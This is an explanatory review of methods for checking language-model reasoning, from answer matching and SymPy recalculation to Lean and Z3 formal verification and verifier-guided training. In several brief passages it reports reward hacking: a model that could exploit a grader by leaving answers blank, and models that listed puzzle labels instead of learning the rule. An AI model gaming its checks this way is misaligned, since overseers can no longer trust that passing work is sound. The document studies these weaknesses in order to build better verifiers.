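Rules that match a reference answer tend to produce false alarms rather than misses. On 500 maths answers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker produced 52 false alarms and no misses. In one false alarm, the reference was 448/15625 and the model gave the exact decimal equivalent, 0.028672. A language model judging the same 500 answers produced 81 false alarms and 168 misses. Those misses are 33.6% of all the answers and a larger share of the wrong ones.

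*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same difference on 400 answers. Whenever a strict set of rules and a small language model disagreed, the model accepted the answer and the rules did not.

Newer models seem to grade answers more accurately. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b graded 114 made-up answers to maths questions, and its only mistake was accepting an empty answer. Most of these cases were simple, though, and a model in training could learn to exploit this mistake by leaving its answers blank.

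A likely reason for the difference is how each checker handles cases it can't decide. A matching rule rejects any answer it can't show to be equal to the reference answer. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, accept any program that passes them all, even if it would fail on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests for one set of coding problems lowered pass rates by up to 28.9%.

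Gupta and Joshi also list exceptions, and conclude that whether a checker errs towards rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones depends on what it tests and who built it. One reward model rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. A rule can also err towards accepting wrong answers if it tests a stand-in for the real goal. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only their labels for the examples. Models learned to list the labels one by one instead, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

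Even a perfect answer checker passes a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, because it compares only final answers. Mistakes in the reference answers can also make its verdicts wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected answers marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. These had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

### Recalculating the working

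Recalculation checks the working and needs no reference answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a version that runs while the model is still writing. The system extracts each mathematical claim and passes it to SymPy, a computer algebra program, which evaluates both sides and compares them.

In variant (a), the left side of "12 × 3 = 38" equals 36, so the check fails. Variant (b) passes because "6 × 0.9 = 5.40" and "30 + 5.40 = 35.40" are both correct.

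If a claim contains variables, the program substitutes sample values. The claim "0.9 × 3*n* = 2.7*n*" holds for every value of *n*. But agreement on a few values isn't proof. The equation *n*² = 3*n* − 2 holds when *n* is 1 or 2 and fails when *n* is 3, so a program that tried only 1 and 2 would pass it.

The checker returns one of four verdicts: the claim holds, it fails, the program can't evaluate it, or the program ran out of time. Only a failure interrupts the model, so a claim the program can't evaluate passes, and the checker is more likely to miss an error than to raise a false alarm. It can still raise false alarms if the parser misreads the text. For example, most readers would understand "36 − 10% = 32.40", but a parser that takes 10% to mean 0.10 would calculate 35.90 and flag the step.

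The check adds little delay because it runs on an ordinary processor while the model continues on a graphics processor. It is less clear whether the check improves results. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested a system that split each problem into parts, solved them and checked the results with SymPy. The system got 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems right in three runs, while the same kind of model without it got all 20 right every time. Most of the variation came from how the model split up the problems. The test was small, and the model alone already scored 100%, so the checks could not have raised the score.

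The system's check on the whole answer caught one error that checking individual steps would have missed. Someone had changed a final answer from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. A similar check would catch variant (b) if someone first wrote the shop's offer into the program.

### Checking the procedure

A procedure check tests whether a solution did what it was supposed to do, regardless of the answer it reached. A simple rule is that every figure a step uses must appear in the question or in an earlier step. A solution that takes 15% off the pens breaks this rule, because 15% isn't in the question. Variant (b) may break it too, since the "two" in "the other two pens" isn't in the question either. That flag would be unrelated to the real error, and writing "12 − 10 = 2" first would avoid it.

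Other rules concern the order of steps, such as VeryTrace's ban on relying on a later claim. A rule for the pen problem might require a solution to calculate the price of the whole purchase before applying the discount. Variant (b) breaks this rule because it applies the discount to $6 without calculating the $36 total.

The table compares the order rule with the two earlier checks. It adds a correct solution that reduces the price of each pen to $2.70 and then multiplies by 12.

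| Solution | Answer matching | Recalculation | Total before discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 12 × 3 = 38 | Flagged if the slip reaches the answer | Flagged | Passed |
| (b) Discount on two pens only | Flagged | Passed | Flagged |
| (c) Tax not mentioned | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| (d) False remark at the end | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Correct, using 12 × $2.70 | Passed | Passed | Flagged (false alarm) |

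The order rule catches the misreading in (b), but only because the rule's author had already read the offer correctly. It also rejects a good method. An auditor who needs everyone to follow the same procedure might accept that, but the rule is a poor way to find errors in open-ended reasoning.

### Which written rules can become programs

The order rule is easy to program because it mentions only things that appear in the text. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this is true of rules that people write. Its system turns a user's corrections to a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) into lasting rules and tries to build a check for each one.

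The system writes an ordinary program to check a rule only if the rule applies in every case and requires a reply to contain certain fields, stay within a word limit, or have a specific value in a particular place. A language model checks the rules that need interpretation. If the system can't build a reliable check for a rule, it keeps a clear rule as advice and sets an ambiguous one aside.

Zhou and colleagues gave 31 clearly specified rules to a system that builds checks. The event that the system observes doesn't contain enough information to judge 19 of them reliably, and the system correctly built no checks for those. It built checks for 11 of the other 12, and 8 of those passed all their test cases, so 26% of the 31 rules got a fully validated check. The results don't separate programs from checks that use a language model, so the share that became pure programs may be smaller. The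 rules concern the habits of coding agents, and the proportion could be quite different for steps in a proof or a calculation.

The system tests each check before using it. It writes three to nine examples, including some that follow the rule, some that break it and some where it doesn't apply. A separate model call then labels the examples without access to the expected labels, and any disagreement blocks the check. The checks made only three mistakes across 176 test examples, but the system wrote those examples itself, so they may leave out unexpected cases.

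Checks of this kind change behaviour. In a separate test with six models, agents followed 54.0% of the relevant preferences when given the rules as text, and 70.1% when the rules came with explicit criteria and a check.

A check also needs the right evidence. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a user wants the agent to keep any comment that explains why a workaround is needed. Checking this requires the file's text from before and after the edit. If the earlier text is missing, the verdict is "unknown", which neither stops the agent nor counts as compliance. Even with both texts, something has to decide whether a reworded comment still gives the same reason.

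In the pen problem, a rule such as "read the whole offer before calculating" would be even harder to check. A program can check only the written steps, and these can begin with "12 × 3 = 36" whether or not the model has processed the words "any order".

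## Translating steps into formal logic and proving them

Recalculation misses the error in variant (b) because it doesn't use the shop's offer, which is written in English. Formal checking can include the offer, but a language model first has to translate the offer and the step that relies on it into formal logic, a process called autoformalisation. Other software then tests whether the conclusion follows.

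That software is usually a proof assistant or a constraint solver. Lean, a proof assistant, is a language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks every inference in a proof and rejects the proof if any inference fails. A language model trained to find proofs usually supplies them. The kernel rejects the model's invalid proofs, so a bad model wastes time but doesn't get false statements certified.

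Z3, a constraint solver, searches for values that make a set of formulas all true at once. To test whether a conclusion follows from premises, a program gives Z3 the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no values satisfy all of them, the conclusion follows. Z3 does this without a language model, but it suits simpler mathematics than Lean does.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, illustrate the method with a very simple step. Given real numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* exceeds *b* and *b* exceeds *c*, the conclusion is that *a* exceeds *c*. A translator has to separate the premises from the conclusion and state what kind of number each letter stands for. In Lean, the result looks like this:

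```
theorem transitivity :
  ∀ (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c), a > c := by sorry
```

The first bracket declares three real numbers, the next two contain the premises, and *a* > *c* is the conclusion. The word "sorry" marks the place where a proof should go.

A prover then tries to replace "sorry" with a proof. It can use the fact that *a* − *c* is the sum of *a* − *b* and *b* − *c*, which are both positive, so *a* − *c* is positive too. The prover also tries to prove the negation, that some numbers satisfy both premises but not the conclusion. This fails because no such numbers exist.

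The faulty version of this step has the same premises but concludes that *c* exceeds *a*. It can't be proved, but its negation is easy to prove. If *a* is 3, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. One counterexample is enough because the statement is supposed to hold for all real numbers.

A formal check marks a step as proved if the prover finds a proof, refuted if the prover proves its negation, and undecided if the prover does neither within its limits on time or attempts.

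A prover can fail to prove a correct step. It may be too weak or stop too early, or the translator may have left out a premise that any reader would supply. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, however long the search. A checker that looks only for proofs therefore can't distinguish a false step from a true one that is hard to prove.

In the pen problem, the verdict on variant (b) depends on how much the translator includes. If it writes only "30 + 5.40 = 35.40", a prover will prove the equation. If it also writes that *n* pens cost 0.9 × 3*n* dollars when *n* is above 10, a prover can refute the claim that 12 pens cost $35.40.

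The false remark in variant (d) translates into the claim that the larger of any two orders costs less per pen. A prover can refute this with orders of five and six pens.

### How VeriCoT checks a solution

VeriCoT uses Z3 to check reasoning in ordinary language, including legal and medical reasoning. It keeps a list of established facts, which starts empty. For each step of a solution, it works as follows:

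1. A model translates the step into a formula. If it still can't do so after several attempts, VeriCoT records the step as untranslatable and goes on to the next one.
2. Z3 tests whether the established facts imply that the formula is false. If they do, VeriCoT records a contradiction and leaves the step out of the facts.
3. Z3 tests whether the facts imply that the formula is true. If they do, the step joins the facts.
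4. If the facts settle the matter neither way, a model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT drops any that contradict the facts. If the remaining premises and the facts together still don't imply the step, VeriCoT records it as ungrounded.

A solution passes only if none of its steps is flagged with an error. The published algorithm still adds an ungrounded step and its premises to the established facts. A later step can therefore pass because it follows from an ungrounded one, even though the solution has already failed.

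Feng and colleagues give an example about a child called Charlie. According to the question, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document sets out who qualifies for benefits. The solution has four steps.

| Step | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
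| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None needed | |

The rule in the third step follows from the document's rule, because anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. The second step needs a new symbol as well as a new premise. The translator first tries to use only the symbols it has already declared, which include a birth year but no age. It then declares a function for a person's age in a given year and tries again. VeriCoT allows up to three such rounds.

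Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report an inconsistency if the second step had been that Charlie was 15 or younger. This seems to be a mistake, because the added premise implies only that he is 18 or younger, so he could still be 15 or younger. The step would be ungrounded by their own definitions, unless the model also supplied a lower limit on his age.

The list of facts starts empty, so information in the question has no effect until a step needs it. In one of the paper's examples, a solution to a puzzle about animals claimed that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats another. This is false because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT flagged the claim as ungrounded rather than as a contradiction, apparently because no earlier step had used the fact about the rabbit.

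The same gap could allow variant (b) to pass verification. When the solution discounts only $6, a model looking for a missing premise might propose that the discount applies only to pens above ten. If no earlier step has used the real offer, no fact contradicts this premise, and Z3 will confirm that the step follows from it. VeryTrace reduces this risk by extracting the question's conditions first. VeriCoT relies on an optional LLM judge to compare each premise with its source.

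That judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to the question or a document as supported by that source, depending on the dataset. It accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises but rated only 77% to 81% of them as necessary for the step. These figures are a model's judgements, so they don't show how often it accepted a bad premise.

### Results on rules, medicine and law

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. ProofWriter contains puzzles made from short lists of facts and rules. BioASQ contains biomedical questions about research abstracts, and the SARA part of LegalBench contains questions about tax law. The last column of the table below is calculated from the figures they reported.

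| Dataset | Solutions verified | Right answers among verified solutions | Right answers overall | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| LegalBench (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, verification is a useful sign that the answer is right. This dataset suits the method best because its puzzles consist of explicit rules. On BioASQ, VeriCoT verified about 86 of the 340 solutions, and these were right only about four percentage points more often than the rest. On LegalBench, it verified about 56 of 367, and the gap was eight points. With so few verified solutions, chance could explain both differences.

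Feng and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of verified solutions that have the right answer, so it covers the solutions that pass, not the ones VeriCoT flags. For detecting wrong answers, precision on BioASQ would be about 20%, because four in five of the flagged solutions had the right answer. Some of those may still contain bad reasoning, but counting them would require labels for the individual steps.

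VeriCoT could verify most of these solutions only because it inferred premises. Without this step, it verified 3.3% of solutions on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on LegalBench. Models leave out most of what their reasoning depends on, as do the people whose writing they are trained on.

Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. Steps could also fail because they led to a contradiction or couldn't be translated into logic, though an untranslatable step isn't necessarily wrong. In a BioASQ solution, one step stated that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). A later step had much larger drug molecules passing through the same channels, and VeriCoT correctly reported a contradiction. In a tax case, the solution remarked that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT marked this harmless remark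 as untranslatable because its logic couldn't express possibility, and the model deleted the step after receiving the verdict.

When models revised their failed solutions in this way, the share that VeriCoT verified rose by about 12 percentage points on average, but the share of right answers barely changed. It fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter, and rose from 81.4% to 82.0% on BioASQ and from 80.0% to 81.4% on LegalBench.

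### Checking mathematics in Lean

Mathematical steps are usually easier to translate than legal ones because more of their premises are explicit. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to translate each step of a solution into Lean, then DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, the prover found a proof, or the prover found none. *Safe* doesn't try to prove the negation, so the last state includes both steps that could be refuted and steps that are undecided.

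One of their examples resembles the pen problem. A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution gives the original price as $36. The translator wrote the discount as the premise that the sale price is 0.4 times the original, and Lean confirmed that $36 follows. Lean would also have confirmed $24 if the translator had misread "60% off" as 60% *of* the original price, so a correct reading of the sentence depends entirely on the translator.

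Liu and colleagues ran this process on 43,652 steps from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 competition problems. It produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of them, which they report as 72.2%, though the counts give 70.6%. Some of the other steps only repeat or summarise, so Safe could probably translate a higher share of the real mathematical claims. The prover proved 25,017 statements, which is 81.2% of those translated and 57% of all steps.

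A valid Lean statement may not mean the same thing as the original step. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated the match in meaning as good for 80.9% of the statements and poor for 18.6%.

The results also show that a failed proof is only weak evidence that a step is wrong. Of the steps that Safe translated but couldn't prove, 40.4% came from solutions with the right answer, compared with 56.7% of the proved steps. Right answers can rest on wrong steps, but this probably doesn't explain all of the 40.4%. The other 43.3% of proved steps came from solutions with wrong answers, which isn't alarming because such a solution may contain only one bad step and many sound ones.

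Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution because of one unproved step. They train a small neural network to estimate from the sequence of states whether the answer is right. On a 500-problem test, the network chose the best of five Llama 3.1 solutions to each problem, and 55.1% of its choices were right, compared with 49.1% for a single solution. A process reward model chose correctly 58.1% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 60.0%.

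*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks steps while the model is still solving the problem. The model decides which steps are critical and submits them one at a time. A specialised translator writes each step in Lean. Another model translates the Lean statement back into English, and a model compares that with the original step. If they differ, the translator tries again, up to four times. The prover then tries to prove the statement and its negation in parallel, so HERMES can return all three verdicts. An undecided step doesn't count as an error, but HERMES warns the solving model to proceed with caution.

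HERMES stores the steps it has proved in a memory, and the translator can use them as premises for later steps. This supplies some of the premises that a step would lack if taken alone.

Ospanov and colleagues report coverage of 87% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 76% on the harder AIME. Coverage is the share of translated steps that the prover could prove, so it corresponds to Safe's 81.2% rather than its 70.6%. The comparison is still loose because the two systems used different solvers, translators and provers, and HERMES checks only the steps that the solving model selects. Human auditors judged 86% of sampled translations faithful on MATH and 80% on AIME.

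Geometry steps were much more likely than others to remain undecided, meaning that HERMES found neither a proof nor a counter-proof. Geometry accounted for 16 of the 50 steps in a sample of undecided steps, compared with one of the 50 in a sample of correctly translated MATH steps. Lean's mathematical library has more than 56,000 entries on algebra and about 5,800 on geometry, so a geometry proof has fewer existing results to build on. A program that treated undecided steps as wrong would penalise solutions for being about geometry.

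HERMES seems to help models solve problems. With it, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 95.8% to 98.4% on MATH and from 50% to 70% on AIME, although the AIME set has only 30 problems. In a test on applied mathematics with the earlier DeepSeek-V3.1, extra translation attempts helped more than extra proof attempts. With four proof attempts per step, allowing four translations instead of one raised accuracy from 16.6% to 30.3%. With four translations, allowing four proof attempts instead of one raised it from 23.7% to 30.3%.

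### Testing translators with faulty twins

The audits of Safe and HERMES don't show whether translators preserve mistakes. Most steps in a typical solution are correct, so a translator could score well overall even if it fixed the errors in the others. Cornish and colleagues test this directly by translating a valid step and a faulty version of it, then trying to prove and refute both translations. A faithful translator should turn the valid step into a true statement and the faulty version into a false one.

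They distinguish three ways in which a translation can be unfaithful:

- Error induction turns a valid step into a false statement.
- Silent correction turns an invalid step into a true statement.
- Semantic drift changes the meaning without making a valid step false or an invalid step true.

The test can detect the first two, because a prover can show whether a statement is true, but it can't detect drift. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would get a perfect score, even though its translations kept none of the steps' content.

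The valid steps came from ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Cornish and colleagues took the 1,179 solutions that human experts had found free of errors and used GPT-5.2 to split them into steps and list the earlier steps each one depends on. They excluded steps that only define something, such as "let *x* = 5", and kept the other 12,784.

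GPT-5.2 also wrote the twins. Its instructions were to change as little as possible and make the mistake plausible, such as a wrong sign or a dropped coefficient. Three models judged that, on average, 97.8% of the changes made the step invalid. People also checked 219 steps and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9% of them. Leaving out every twin judged still valid changed no score by more than 0.01, so those few twins can't explain the results.

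The test combines the failures it can detect into one number:

L = ½*r* + ½*s* + *u*

Here *r* is the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refuted, *s* is the share of faulty twins whose translation it proved, and *u* is the share of all inputs for which the translator produced no usable Lean statement. We multiply *r* and *s* by one half because half of the inputs are valid steps and half are faulty twins.

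For example, suppose a translator receives 100 valid steps and their 100 twins, and produces nothing usable for 20 of the 200. The prover refutes 5 of the translated valid steps and proves 30 of the translated twins. Then *r* is 0.05, *s* is 0.30 and *u* is 0.10, so *L* is 0.275, or 55 failures in 200 inputs.

L is a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations. Undecided statements count towards none of the three terms, so a weak prover can only make L smaller. A high L is therefore strong evidence against a translator, but a low L is only weak evidence in its favour.

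Cornish and colleagues call *s* the false positive rate because they count a proved statement as a positive. In error detection, their false positive is a missed error, and their false negative, a valid step whose translation the prover refutes, is a false alarm.

### Translators that repair mistakes

Cornish and colleagues tested eight translators. Four were small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained for the task (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun). The other four were general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus).

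All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently, turning faulty twins into provable statements. Goedel did best on valid steps, with the fewest refuted translations and the fewest unusable ones, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction, most clearly on the three harder sets of problems. It still had the best overall score of the four, because its advantage in refuted and unusable translations outweighed its silent corrections.

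Cornish and colleagues attribute this pattern to training. Developers train these translators to produce statements that are correct and provable, and a faithful translation of a faulty step cannot be both. The paper's method of calculating *s* may also contribute, because it counts proved twins as a share of all twins, including those for which the translator produced nothing usable. A translator that often fails therefore has fewer chances to silently correct a step, and Goedel fails least often.

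The general models made fewer silent corrections than any of the specialised ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had lower overall scores than Goedel on all four sets of problems. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the general models are much larger and their prompt instructed them not to correct mistakes and included examples of false statements translated faithfully. It is unclear how much of their advantage would remain without those instructions.

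The general models still made some silent corrections, as these examples show.

| Translator | Faulty step | Translation | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | The translator corrected the result |
| Kimina | If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | The same, but *x* must be a whole number | No whole number satisfies the premise, so any conclusion follows |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(*n*² + 5*n* + 4) = 1/((*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)) | The same, but *n* must be a whole number | Whole-number division in Lean rounds both sides down to 0 |
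| GPT-5.2 | The line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | The geometry has disappeared |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | The same equation, as both premise and conclusion | The premise already assumes the conclusion |

Only StepFun's translation corrects the mistake itself. The others keep the wrong figure or sign and alter something around it, which makes the change harder to notice. A reader comparing Kimina's translation with the original would find 51 in both, and would have to know that *x* was originally a real number to see the problem.

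Error induction was less common. It can happen when a translator leaves out a condition. In one example, an identity held for the three roots of a particular equation. Herald's translation dropped the equation and kept only the condition that the three numbers multiply to 1. The prover refuted the translated statement with the numbers 1, −1 and −1. A checker relying on Herald would have flagged a correct step as an error and given a convincing counterexample.

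The researchers repeated the test on the specialised translators, using twins made by a simple program that changed a number or an operator, or added a "not". The ranking of the four stayed the same on every set of problems. For Goedel, the share of twins that came out as provable rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that cruder mistakes are easier for a strong model to spot and repair. The program also sometimes produced twins that were still true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", and these may have contributed to the rise because a good translator should make them provable.

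These results matter for HERMES because it uses the same Goedel translator. Its back-translation should catch a change from 118 to 108, because the English version would contain a different number. It may be less reliable when the translation only restricts *x* to whole numbers, since the two English sentences could look almost the same. If such a translation passes this check and the prover proves it, HERMES reports the faulty step as correct and stores it as a possible premise for later steps.

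## Whether fixed rules could catch every error

Better translators and provers would remove many of these failures. Three facts suggest that no set of fixed rules could catch every reasoning error without also flagging good reasoning, though they limit rules less than one might expect. First, no program can decide for every argument whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Second, ordinary reasoning steps leave premises out, and someone has to judge which ones a reader may supply. Third, a lot of good reasoning isn't deductive, so its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true.

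### No program can decide validity

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some". In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can correctly decide, for every first-order argument, whether it is valid.

In its modern form, Turing's proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always got this right. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. Turing also showed how to describe any computing machine in first-order premises, so that the conclusion "the machine stops" follows from them exactly when the machine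 does stop. A program that could decide whether any first-order argument is valid could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist.

No fixed rule can flag every invalid deductive step and no others, because it would have to decide whether any given argument is valid, and no algorithm can do that for first-order logic as a whole. But a program that works through every possible proof in turn will eventually confirm any valid argument, though it may search forever if the argument is invalid. A checker with a time limit can therefore catch every invalid step by flagging all the steps it hasn't yet proved, but it will also flag valid steps that are hard to prove. If it passes the unproved steps instead, it will miss some invalid ones.

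Much everyday reasoning also stays within smaller parts of logic where a program can always determine whether a step is valid. One is linear arithmetic, which covers sums and comparisons in which unknowns are multiplied only by fixed numbers. Suppose a step in a solution to the pen problem is that any order of more than ten pens costs more than $27. The premises are *c* = 2.7*n* and *n* > 10. A program adds the negation of the conclusion, *c* ≤ 27, and substitutes 2.7*n* for *c*. This gives *n* ≤ 10, which contradicts *n* > 10, so the step is valid.

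If the solution had claimed "more than $30", the negation would give *n* ≤ 11.1, which is compatible with *n* > 10. Eleven pens cost $29.70, so that claim would be false. With more unknowns, the program eliminates them one at a time until only plain numbers remain, so it always finishes.

This fails for problems that multiply unknown whole numbers together, which are common in number theory, because no general procedure exists for them. But most steps that models write are short, and a prover can often confirm a short step quickly even in a logic that is undecidable overall. The 1936 theorem therefore gives little reason to expect trouble with a typical step.

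### Missing premises

"The order is for 12 pens, so it gets 10% off" isn't valid as written, because it leaves out the shop's offer, which any reader of the question would supply. But every argument becomes valid if someone adds the right premise. Variant (b), for example, becomes valid if we add "if ten pens cost $30 and the other two cost $6, the order costs $35.40". A checker that fills gaps therefore needs a way to decide which premises a solution may use, and VeriCoT leaves that decision to language models.

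Valid arguments can also be bad. Palomar College's *What is a Fallacy?* gives the example of an argument that all members of an association are ignorant and no ignorant person has an opinion worth considering, so no member has an opinion worth considering. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument is an attack on the members instead of their opinions.

A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the list of premises in advance, as logic puzzles do. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a puzzle in which a model established that someone called Alvaro faced adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing goals, then concluded that Alvaro overcame the challenge. Nothing in the puzzle supports that conclusion, so it is an error. In a conversation about a real person,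 a listener might accept the same inference as a reasonable guess.

With a closed list of premises, a program can reject an unsupported step without judging how plausible it is. Outside puzzles, though, a program restricted to such a list would flag nearly everything. VeriCoT, for example, could verify hardly any solutions without adding premises.

### Massey's asymmetry thesis

The philosopher Gerald Massey raised a related problem in papers of 1975 and 1981. Logicians show that an argument is valid by finding a valid form that it fits. Massey's claim, known as the asymmetry thesis, is that they have no equivalent way to show that an argument is invalid, because an argument that fits an invalid form may also fit a valid one.

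Textbooks list "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" as an invalid form, called affirming the consequent. Here is an argument that fits it:

- If some pen in the order has a discount, every pen in it has one.
- Every pen in the order has a discount.
- Therefore, some pen in the order has a discount.

The conclusion follows, since the order contains pens. Massey used an example of the same kind. The valid form appears only when one looks inside the sentences at the words "some" and "every". Even if a logician finds no valid form for an argument, a richer logic might contain one. A program that flagged every step with the form of affirming the consequent would therefore raise some false alarms.

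One of several replies from philosophers is that some argument forms have only invalid instances. In "P or not P; therefore Q and not Q", the premise is always true and the conclusion always false, whatever P and Q stand for. This refutes the thesis in its most general form, but it is little use to a checker because few solutions contain a step that bad.

A critic can also show that a step is invalid without using its logical form, by describing a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Orders of five and six pens are such a situation for the false remark in variant (d). But a prover's counterexample refutes only the formal version of a step, so someone still has to check that the English premises allow the situation.

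In *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, Botting accepts that "this has an invalid form, so it is invalid" isn't a valid argument, but replies that it may still be a good one. If a competent search finds no valid form, that is some evidence that none exists. This seems right, and it fits the results from Safe, where a failed proof was weak evidence of a bad step. But this defence makes the criticism of bad arguments a matter of likelihood, which is closer to calibrated judgement than to a fixed rule.

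*Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* traces Massey's view to the assumption that a critic must prove an argument formally invalid to show that it commits a fallacy. Most writers on fallacies have since adopted a non-formal approach, which lets a critic reject variant (b) simply because it misreads the offer. That is a good objection, but a programmer can't turn "misreads the offer" into a general test.

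### Good steps that aren't valid

Suppose a solution includes the inference that a shop's next delivery will arrive within two days because its last 200 did. The inference is sensible but not deductively valid, because the next van could break down. A checker that flagged every invalid step would flag this one, as well as most of the reasoning in science and medicine.

Probability theory provides fixed rules for some of this reasoning. For example, suppose 2% of a factory's pens are defective, and a test flags 90% of the defective pens and 5% of the good ones. A solution might give the probability that a flagged pen is defective as 90%. Out of 1,000 pens, the test would flag 18 of the 20 defective ones and 49 of the 980 good ones, so the correct figure is 18 out of 67, about 27%. A program could catch this error as easily as a multiplication mistake.

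But the 2% doesn't come from probability theory. It might be the rate for the whole factory, when the pen came from a machine that had been failing all week. If that machine's rate were 20%, the correct answer would be about 82%, and the claim of 90% would be much less misleading. The program can check the calculation, but someone has to choose which rate applies.

Causal claims raise the same difficulty. If sales rose after the shop introduced its discount, the cause may have been the discount, or it may have been the school term starting that week. The sales figures could be the same in both cases, so no calculation on those figures alone can distinguish them. A designer could require a randomised experiment for every causal claim, and a program could probably check for one. But this rule would reject the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, which rests mainly on other kinds of evidence.

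### How much the argument establishes

In open-ended reasoning, any fixed rule will miss some errors or flag some good steps. This happens more because premises are missing and inputs are uncertain than because of undecidability, which is seldom the obstacle in a short step.

The 1936 theorem also applies to LLM judges, because they are programs too, so it doesn't show that they catch the errors that rules miss. A judge can give a verdict where a prover would keep searching, but only experiments can show how often that verdict is right.

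A judgement can also be a comment instead of a number. For variant (c), a reader could write "this assumes there is no tax", which is more useful to the person fixing the solution than "5% likely to be wrong". Probabilities are useful for other tasks, such as deciding which solutions to check more closely.

### Training models to write checkable steps

Even if all of this is true, developers can still use fixed rules by training the model to write steps that a simple detector can check, instead of building a detector that can handle anything the model writes.

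Chen and colleagues do this with a method called PRoSFI (Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates). They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles from a dataset called ProverQA, which gives each premise in both English and formal logic. One puzzle has these premises, along with an irrelevant one about somebody else:

- Hattie has moral courage.
- Everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles.
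- If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.

The model must decide whether it is true that Hattie does *not* gain community respect. It first reasons in ordinary language, then writes a structured list of steps. For each step, it lists the premises or earlier steps used, states one new conclusion in formal logic and names the logical rule applied. Here it concludes in the first step that Hattie stands up for her principles, and in the second that the statement about community respect is false. A step may use at most four premises or earlier steps, which keeps it easy to prove. A program then passes each step to a prover.

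The reward is 1 if the answer is right and the prover confirms every step, and 0.3 if the answer is right but the prover doesn't confirm every step. A wrong answer in the correct format gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0. A valid step that the prover can't confirm lowers the reward as much as an invalid one, so training favours steps that are easy to confirm. This makes undecidability much less important. The puzzle's fixed list of premises also determines what the model may assume.

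The table compares PRoSFI with two other ways of training the same model. "Sound" means the answer was right and an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, found the reasoning valid. The extra set contains harder puzzles.

| Training method | Right answers, hard set | Sound, hard set | Right answers, extra set | Sound, extra set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
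| Reward for complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Training on final answers alone produced a model that usually reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. PRoSFI more than tripled the share of sound solutions on the hard set without reducing the share of right answers. Asking for complete Lean proofs helped much less, because a model this small rarely wrote one that worked.

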